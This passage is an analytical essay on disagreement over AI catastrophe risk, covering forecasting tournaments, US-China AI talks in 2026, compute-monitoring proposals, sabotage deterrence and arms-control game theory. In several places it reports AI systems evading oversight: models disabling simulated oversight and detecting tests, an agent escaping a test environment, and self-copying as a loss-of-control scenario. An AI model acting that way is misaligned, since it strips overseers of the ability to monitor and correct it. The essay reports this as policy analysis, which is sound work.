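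The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports how two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed during the project. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The paper adds that many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

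Each side could summarise the other's case well, which the Institute took as moderate evidence against the simplest explanation for their disagreement, that they had misunderstood each other. But a reader who commented on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out an important claim. The concerned group had begun their own summary by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics tended to think that a long chain of events all had to happen before AI could kill everyone, and they distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future.

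The final estimate depends heavily on which chain of steps the forecaster chooses. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps. Someone who gives each step a 60% chance gets about 22%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the results is close to the real one, even though the two people differ only by a factor of six at each step. If survival instead requires three independent successes, each with a 60% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 78%.

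The two groups started from very different prior probabilities. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Their disagreement is therefore consistent with a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who proved that rational people cannot disagree if they have the same priors and common knowledge of each other's current estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

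Shared evidence can even widen the gap between two estimates when the priors differ. Suppose both sides accept that a new experimental result is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, they should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. An estimate of 25% would rise to 77%, but one of 0.1% only to 1%. Both sides would have updated correctly, yet the gap would have grown from 25 percentage points to 76. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would reduce the original estimates to about 3% and 0.01%.

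The Institute also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. But averaged over the possible answers, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only 1.2 points.

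The two groups mostly found different questions informative. For the concerned participants, the most informative were about alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Economic growth and progress on many ordinary AI abilities dominate public discussion, but learning about them would do little to change either group's estimates. One highly informative question was whether participants' own peers would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since peers can notice evidence that one has missed, but it also means that members of a group may wait for one another to change their minds first.

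This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups' estimates were closer when the question covered a longer period and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. They also gave almost the same chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

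### Fast progress and slow institutions

People who agree that AI is improving quickly can still disagree about how dangerous it is. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who are starting a research organisation called STABL, published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026. They expect rapid gains in capability to continue and consider AI transformative, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations can. Narayanan and Kapoor took a related view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species.

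In one example from Kapoor and colleagues, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They think many AI executives overlook such bottlenecks, and that some of the industry's strongest critics do too when they treat slowing capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. They want more attention to resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from AI systems that they expect to be widely available.

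A better measure of capability would not settle this disagreement. Two governments could accept the same benchmark score and still disagree about whether the model is about to overwhelm society or is a useful tool that hospitals would take a decade to adopt. A country can also build resilience without a rival's agreement, by protecting its own hospitals and power grid.

The bottleneck argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. A hospital's slow procurement rules delay the benefits of AI, but not a criminal who uses it to break into the hospital's network. The dispute is also partly about capability. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.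 If agents produce good open-ended research, one of the group's reasons for doubting forecasts of explosive progress will be weaker, but clinical trials will still take time.

### The disputed probability of nuclear war

Experts have disagreed about the risk of nuclear war too. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even." McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later put the risk of nuclear escalation at perhaps one in a hundred, although he and Kennedy had attended the same meetings and seen the same intelligence. Kennedy's odds imply 67 to 100 million expected deaths, while Bundy's imply about 2 million.

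Experts still disagree about the risk of nuclear catastrophe. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among 110 nuclear specialists and 1% among 41 experienced forecasters. This fivefold gap is similar to the sixfold gap over AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. A disputed probability therefore does not by itself distinguish AI from nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals without resolving the dispute over nuclear risk.

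They agreed much more about what would happen if someone used the weapons. Official American estimates of Soviet deaths in an all-out attack, without evacuation, differed only by a factor of two, and even Nitze did not dispute what a warhead would do to an inhabited city. But the tournament's groups differed about sevenfold on the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction, partly because this depends on the uncertain climate effects of smoke. Negotiators could leave that question open because even the lower estimates were terrible enough.

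With AI, experts disagree about the consequence too. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides gave powerful AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so almost none of their disagreement was about whether people would build it. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each side's final estimate of catastrophe by that chance gives a rough probability of catastrophe once the AI exists. That probability is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The comparison with nuclear use is imperfect, because building a powerful AI system is more like building a warhead than exploding one. But AI has no single later event, like a missile launch, after which everyone agrees that millions will die.

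How AI would cause a disaster is also unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a severe loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions. A government worried about a nuclear strike had to watch for missiles leaving their silos. With AI, it might have to watch models' behaviour in tests, their access to computer networks, or the decisions of companies that install them.

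### Expected loss and missing track records

A wide spread of probabilities does not have to prevent action. Take 8 billion people and treat an existential catastrophe as killing all of them. The sceptics' 0.12% then implies an expected loss of 9.6 million lives, and the concerned group's 20% implies 1.6 billion. Suppose that a precaution would reduce the risk by a tenth, and that a government values each life saved at $1 million:

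| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |
| Expected deaths | 9.6 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected lives saved by the precaution | 960,000 | 160 million |
| Value of the precaution | $960 billion | $160 trillion |

Both groups should support the precaution if it costs $100 billion. If it costs $5 trillion, perhaps because it delays very profitable technology, only the concerned group should support it. The disagreement therefore matters most for expensive measures, which a government would also least want to take while its rival carries on.

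AI researchers agree more about giving safety research a higher priority than about how fast AI should progress. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, despite their very different estimates of the danger. But when asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, about 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists also signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority", without committing to a probability or a particular limit.

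The calculation also assumes that governments will trust the probabilities, and they have reasons not to. No one can check a forecast of extinction against hundreds of outcomes, as people can with a weather forecaster's claims of a 20% chance of rain. Forecasters' records on related questions also give reason for doubt. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

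These mistakes show that forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but not that they underestimated the danger. Still, sceptics who expected AI to take several centuries to displace humanity have more reason than others to reconsider. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, but think their familiarity with the technology makes their guesses worth using alongside other evidence.

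Governments have acted on untested probabilities before. Kennedy could not check his estimate of the odds of war against a long series of similar crises, and Weinberger defended planning for the worst case. But assuming the worst about a rival usually supports building more weapons, while assuming the worst about AI itself supports slowing down. A government that distrusts speculative figures can therefore accept one kind of worst-case estimate and reject the other, and its rival may suspect that it chose whichever suited its plans.

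### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives no single probability for loss of control of AI. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

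This approach avoids the false precision of averaging estimates that range from zero to 99%. It also lets sceptics and concerned forecasters agree on a description of the evidence while still differing about what will happen next. For example, the report states that models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and can sometimes detect that they are being tested, but that the systems it reviewed lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control.

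The agreement has limited official standing. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of the report's advisory panel. The panel gave only technical advice, and the governments involved did not have to endorse the conclusions. Bengio's team made no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

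Experts cannot yet say how capable a model must be before the chance of losing control justifies compulsory safeguards, which is the most serious gap for rivals who want to set a limit. Descriptions of the evidence also become outdated quickly. The report, which covers work published before December 2025, says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR estimated that agents could complete tasks six times as long with 80% reliability.

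## What the United States and China agree about AI danger

The American and Chinese governments describe the dangers of AI without assigning probabilities to them. Both worry about misuse and say that people must stay in control. Each also fears falling behind the other, which gives it a reason to develop AI faster even if that increases the dangers they share.

### Official descriptions of the danger

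In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Its aims are to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). American intelligence agencies judged in their 2025 threat assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Loss of control is less prominent in American statements. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

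A Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. In the first version, the committee warned that AI could automate cyberattacks and help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also considered a future in which AI systems copy themselves, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. It listed other countries' export restrictions as a risk too, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

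| Danger | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyberattacks on government systems and infrastructure | Cyberattacks, and help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Loss of control | Trump dismisses a threat to humanity, but his officials want humans involved in military decisions | AI must "always" remain under human control, and future systems might try to seize it |
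| Falling behind the rival | China intends to take the lead | Export restrictions could hold China back |

The two governments agree most clearly about misuse, though each may see the other as a source of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, has said attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

Their agreement about control is harder to interpret. "Human control" could mean keeping a model from escaping its developer or keeping a weapon from firing without an order, and leaders can endorse the phrase without saying which they mean. China also has a strategic reason to support caution, since a joint slowdown would hurt the leader more than the country in second place. Its concern may still be sincere. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, described Chinese worries that the United States does not regulate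 its most advanced models well enough. China would have reason to fear an accident with an American model whichever country was ahead.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Analysts usually state the gap between Chinese and American AI models in months. They take a Chinese model, find the earliest American model that was equally capable, and count the time between the two releases. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That spring the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model and put it three to six months behind the best models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, evaluated the same model and put it about eight months behind.

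DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed partly because they used different tests. DeepSeek relied largely on public benchmarks, while CAISI included unpublished questions, which developers cannot train on even by accident. They also had different interests. A Chinese company benefits from appearing close to the frontier, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls that are supposed to keep China behind. Epoch AI measured an average over several years, so its figure could be right even if either of the others was wrong.

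All these figures are small compared with the uncertainty in the underlying scores. At the average rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month gap equals between seven and eight points, about the width of the interval around a single leading model's score. Averaging over many models makes the long-run estimate more reliable, but a government that wants to know today's gap has only a few recent models to compare.

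A lag in months is also easy to misread. If a Chinese model matches an American one from eight months ago, China may need more or less than eight months to match today's best American model, depending on future progress, including how many chips China can obtain. Because analysts count from release dates, they also miss the time that a company has a finished model before releasing it.

### The summit agreement of September 2026

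The Biden administration held an earlier AI dialogue with China in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

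Later that year Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries reached before the new talks. The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed.

Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive talks between the United States and China about AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the model alarmed officials in both capitals, who began discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. Specialists were still arguing about how large an advance Mythos was, so the two governments evidently did not need an agreed measurement to start talking.

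Bessent's team met Chinese officials in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by the Washington Examiner, had expected the two sides to try only to define basic terms, such as "frontier model". According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the governments wanted the dialogue to produce consensus on major risks, such as AI agents escaping control.

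At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The accounts otherwise match closely, and in both, the governments promise another exchange in or by November.

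The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China did not use the term in its own account. Trump uses it for AI in general because he dislikes the older name, whereas OpenAI's leaders use it for systems far beyond human ability. An official deciding whether a failure was an "SI incident" could reach opposite answers depending on which meaning applied.

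Trump's support for cooperation was limited. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October, a week after the summit, that he had rejected such calls and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quoted him telling reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a means of competing, which made "aggressive action together" very difficult.

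### Shenzhen and the November round

In early October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November round might cover, based on conversations with people close to the talks. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), it put a common system for classifying and grading risks first. It argued that the two sides could not coordinate on anything more complicated unless they agreed on what "major risk" meant. It also wanted rules for reporting incidents and a dialogue in which more countries had a voice.

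This is close to the argument that rivals must agree on the size of a danger before they can limit it, although agreeing on a grade requires less than agreeing on a probability or a count. Two governments could both give the highest danger grade to a model that copies itself to outside computers while disagreeing about how likely such copying is.

Bessent described a similar agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

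Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. They nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

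Bessent reported the most concrete result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This extends the Lima understanding beyond nuclear weapons. The leaders could accept it without estimating the danger of autonomous weapons. Bessent did not explain which operations count as major or how involved a human must be. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's general call for human control but does not mention military operations.

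The round of dialogue promised for November had apparently not taken place by 24 November, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Incident reports, warning signs and joint tests

An incident channel needs a clear trigger, but not a common measure of how dangerous AI is. The United States and Russia have a clear trigger for missile tests, because both know what a launch of a long-range ballistic missile is. Officials on the AI channel would face harder cases. The governments have not said, for example, whether an event like the OpenAI agent's escape in September would require an alert. If every escape from a test environment triggered one, the channel might carry many minor reports,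 but if only serious harm did, the warning could come too late.

A list of events that both governments agree to report would help. It could include a model copying itself outside its developer's control or disabling the software that monitors it. Such a list suits governments that disagree about probabilities, because one that doubts the danger may still be able to name in advance what would change its mind, like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment.

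Each government would also have reason to stay silent. By reporting an escaped model, it would reveal to a rival that it had lost control of something valuable, and perhaps where to look for it. Early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch whether or not anyone announces it, but a company could hide a failure inside its own data centre. Yuyuan Tantian wanted rules on deadlines, the information each side must share and the consequences of not reporting. A penalty would deter concealment only if the other side had some chance of discovering it.

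Joint tests would reveal less about failures. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. They could begin with a model whose weights are public, since both can already download it and neither would expose a secret by testing it. If their testers got different results, they could compare test harnesses and scoring rules to find out why. But success with a public model would not show that either side would allow tests of its most advanced unreleased models.

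### Monitoring for early warning

A more ambitious idea is for each country to warn the other before it trains a very powerful model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published by the security website War on the Rocks, examines such an agreement. Each government would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on specified chips. It could still carry out a declared run if it allowed monitoring.

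The process would work as follows:

1. National laws require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips.
2. A technical body that both governments run receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with inventories of chips and other evidence.
3. If the evidence does not match, the body asks for limited access to the site.
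4. If there has been a serious breach, consequences that the governments agreed on beforehand follow, such as tougher inspections or a loss of market access.

The agreement would not limit capability, so the governments would not have to decide how dangerous a model is. But they would have to expect to gain from warning each other. Daley thinks this is plausible if both expect development to continue and neither believes that a small lead will last. If a large lead could bring lasting dominance, the leader would have no reason to give it up. Bessent's statement that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead suggests that the second condition may not hold in Washington.

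Daley's main concern is a trade-off between assurance and exposure. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the site uses them. A rival could use the same information to learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its military. If the host withholds data, the rival is less certain that the host is complying, and the rival's domestic critics can demand more intrusive inspections, which would give the host even more to fear. Better AI analysis helps monitors detect violations, but it can worsen the problem by also helping them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A government also has to consider what a rival's future systems could extract from the data it shares today.

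Politics shaped the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. American seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. Daley argues that each government based its number on how much doubt it would tolerate, not on the science. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that required inspections.

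Daley proposes to reduce the problem through what he calls filterability. Monitors would separate the answer to a specific question, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, from other information, and the host could check what they had kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley acknowledges that no one has shown this can be done for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. He also wants joint technical tests before negotiators settle their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, and he thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

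Timing is a serious problem even if both sides cooperate. At the rate estimated earlier for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, a training run of 10^26 operations could take about 18 days. If officials needed three weeks to request access and reach the site, they would arrive after the run had finished, and the developer could already have copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenges. Like other limits based on training compute, his system would also miss gains from longer reasoning.

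### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers think the United States and China could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country would sabotage a rival that seemed about to build superintelligence alone. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks on data centres and go as far as missile strikes. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and thought the threat could keep both countries from racing.

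Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into steps and gives his own estimate for each, using the case in which the United States leads:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% |
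| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they illustrate how the argument can fail even if each step is more likely than not. The six-month delay is also close to the entire estimated gap between the two countries' models. If American development stopped for six months while China kept working, China would move ahead if it had been three months behind, but not if it had been eight months behind. Washington would therefore probably see the same attack as more threatening if it believed the lower estimate of the gap. Delaney expects China would have to slow its own development too, because otherwise the United States would be more likely to retaliate.

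The threat works only if a government can recognise when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but Delaney notes that superintelligence has no clear threshold. The United States could add computing power in small steps and never give China an obvious moment to act. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might not recognise that it was close even with good intelligence about American laboratories. A sudden breakthrough in training methods could also surprise anyone.

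Delaney replies that uncertainty can itself deter, as when Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. Delaney adds that an attacker would probably begin with minor sabotage, so its rival would learn where the limits were before a war started. These replies explain how China could communicate its limit, but not how China could tell whether the United States had crossed it.

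False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were close and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

With these invented but fairly generous figures, about seven alarms in ten would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary data centres, but if it waited for more evidence it might act too late. During the missile gap, American agencies overestimated a Soviet force that they could later photograph, whereas a rival's progress towards superintelligence may never be visible from outside.

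Delaney suggests that supporters of this kind of deterrence might accept weaker security at data centres, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and sabotage it without missiles. But the same weakness would help a rival steal a model. He also thinks the standoff could last only if each country could verify that the other was not secretly racing ahead, which would require the kind of monitoring Daley describes.

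## Theory and experiments on cooperation when a danger is uncertain

If two governments fear the same disaster, it seems that each should hold back to protect itself, even if the other doesn't threaten sabotage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when this is true. Economists have tested part of the answer in laboratory experiments with students and small sums of money.

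### An arms game with a shared disaster

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race to build a weapon or hold back. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Country A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

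Now suppose that if either country races, it risks a disaster that would hurt both equally. Let d be each country's expected loss from that disaster (probability times harm).

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −d, 4 − d |
| **A races** | 4 − d, −d | 1 − d, 1 − d |

If d is greater than 1, A no longer gains by racing against a country that holds back. But if B races, the disaster is equally likely whatever A does, so A should race too. The game now has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race. This is a coordination game, and A's best choice depends on q, the probability that B will hold back. A should hold back if:

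q × d > 1

If A puts the expected loss at 2, it should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If A puts the loss at 10, a chance of about 10 per cent that B will hold back is enough. If A puts the loss below 1, it should race however much it trusts B.

The two countries do not have to agree on d. If A's estimate is 2 and B's is 10, both can hold back as long as each is confident enough that the other will too. But both estimates have to be above 1, which represents what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 20 per cent would hold back only if the harm from the disaster were more than five times that gain. At a probability of 0.12 per cent, the harm would have to be more than 830 times the gain.

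Two governments may race even if both privately fear the danger. Suppose that both secretly put d at 4, so each would hold back if it saw more than a 25 per cent chance that the other would. But each thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other takes the danger seriously, and expects the other to race otherwise. Both therefore race and get −3 instead of 3, although they agree about the danger. Both would still race if A's spies discovered B's estimate, because B would still expect A to race and would race itself, and A would know this.

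This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. If each country that races adds its own expected loss of d, then A gets −d by holding back against a racing rival and 1 − 2d by racing. If d is greater than 1, A should hold back whatever B does, so it doesn't need to know what B believes. This version probably suits accidents in which each developer's carelessness adds to the danger. The coordination game fits better if one country racing would be enough to cause the disaster.

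### What a number adds

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to expect it. A focal point must be conspicuous but need not be the best choice.

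A number can be a focal point for negotiators. A limit of 10^26 operations on a training run could serve as one even if neither government thought the danger started at that number. But a focal point helps only people who already want to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both countries know which outcome they would prefer and still race.

The political scientist James Fearon described another use for a number that both sides accept in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from war, and both would prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60. But if each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at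 least 60, and no division can satisfy both.

Rival countries could settle the matter by comparing what they know about their own strength. But Fearon argued that each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength, because a country that seems stronger gets a better settlement. So neither can believe the other's claims unless making them would harm a country that was bluffing.

Governments have similar incentives when they talk about a shared danger, since the leading country would lose the most from a slowdown. A measurement that both rivals can repeat would limit how far either could exaggerate the danger or play it down. It would not reveal a government's intentions, though, and Fearon also described wars that better information would not prevent. A country may fight a rival that is gaining power because it cannot trust that rival to keep a bargain once the rival is stronger.

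### When monitoring makes a country less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) applies Fearon's puzzle to arms races, which are also costly and far more common than wars. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked, and they ask why states so rarely do this.

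In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches it. If future gains count as much as present ones, the first state will keep an agreement when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward for compliance that the other state can offer and then withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is what the first state gains by arming successfully instead of being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

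Suppose that S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the agreement holds when the chance of detection is at least 11 per cent. The required chance of detection rises to 57 per cent if arming has a 30 per cent chance of success. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is a problem for AI if a training run takes only a few weeks. Coe and Vaynman add that a complete ban needs closer monitoring than a high limit, because the first few hidden weapons change the balance of power more than a few above a high limit would.

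Monitoring also has an upper limit. Inspectors who come to count weapons may learn how to attack the base or discover how weak the rest of the army is. If they learn enough, their government may prefer to use the information rather than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off between transparency and security, a workable agreement would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

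Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different settings, whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons without searching Saddam Hussein's palaces, but the same searches could have helped the United States overthrow him. The documents they cite are good evidence that governments worried about such risks, but it is harder to show that the trade-off decided the outcome. They attribute the success of the talks on intermediate-range missiles partly to a new Soviet judgement that inspections would embarrass the military without weakening it, but the political leaders who made that judgement may have wanted a treaty for other reasons too.

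Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies make the trade-off worse. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have limited warships, rockets and aircraft. The difficulty depends on how easily an inspector can tell a military use from a civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the army and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and they will learn more than they need to check compliance if the technology is everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is deeply integrated.

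### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, economists then at Columbia University, studied what happens when people know that a catastrophe is possible but are unsure how bad it would be or what would trigger it. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. They had climate negotiations in mind but did not tell the students.

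Each student received €11 to buy poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. A separate fund of €20 ensured that nobody ended with a net loss. Students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute. They played five practice rounds with changing partners before the round that counted.

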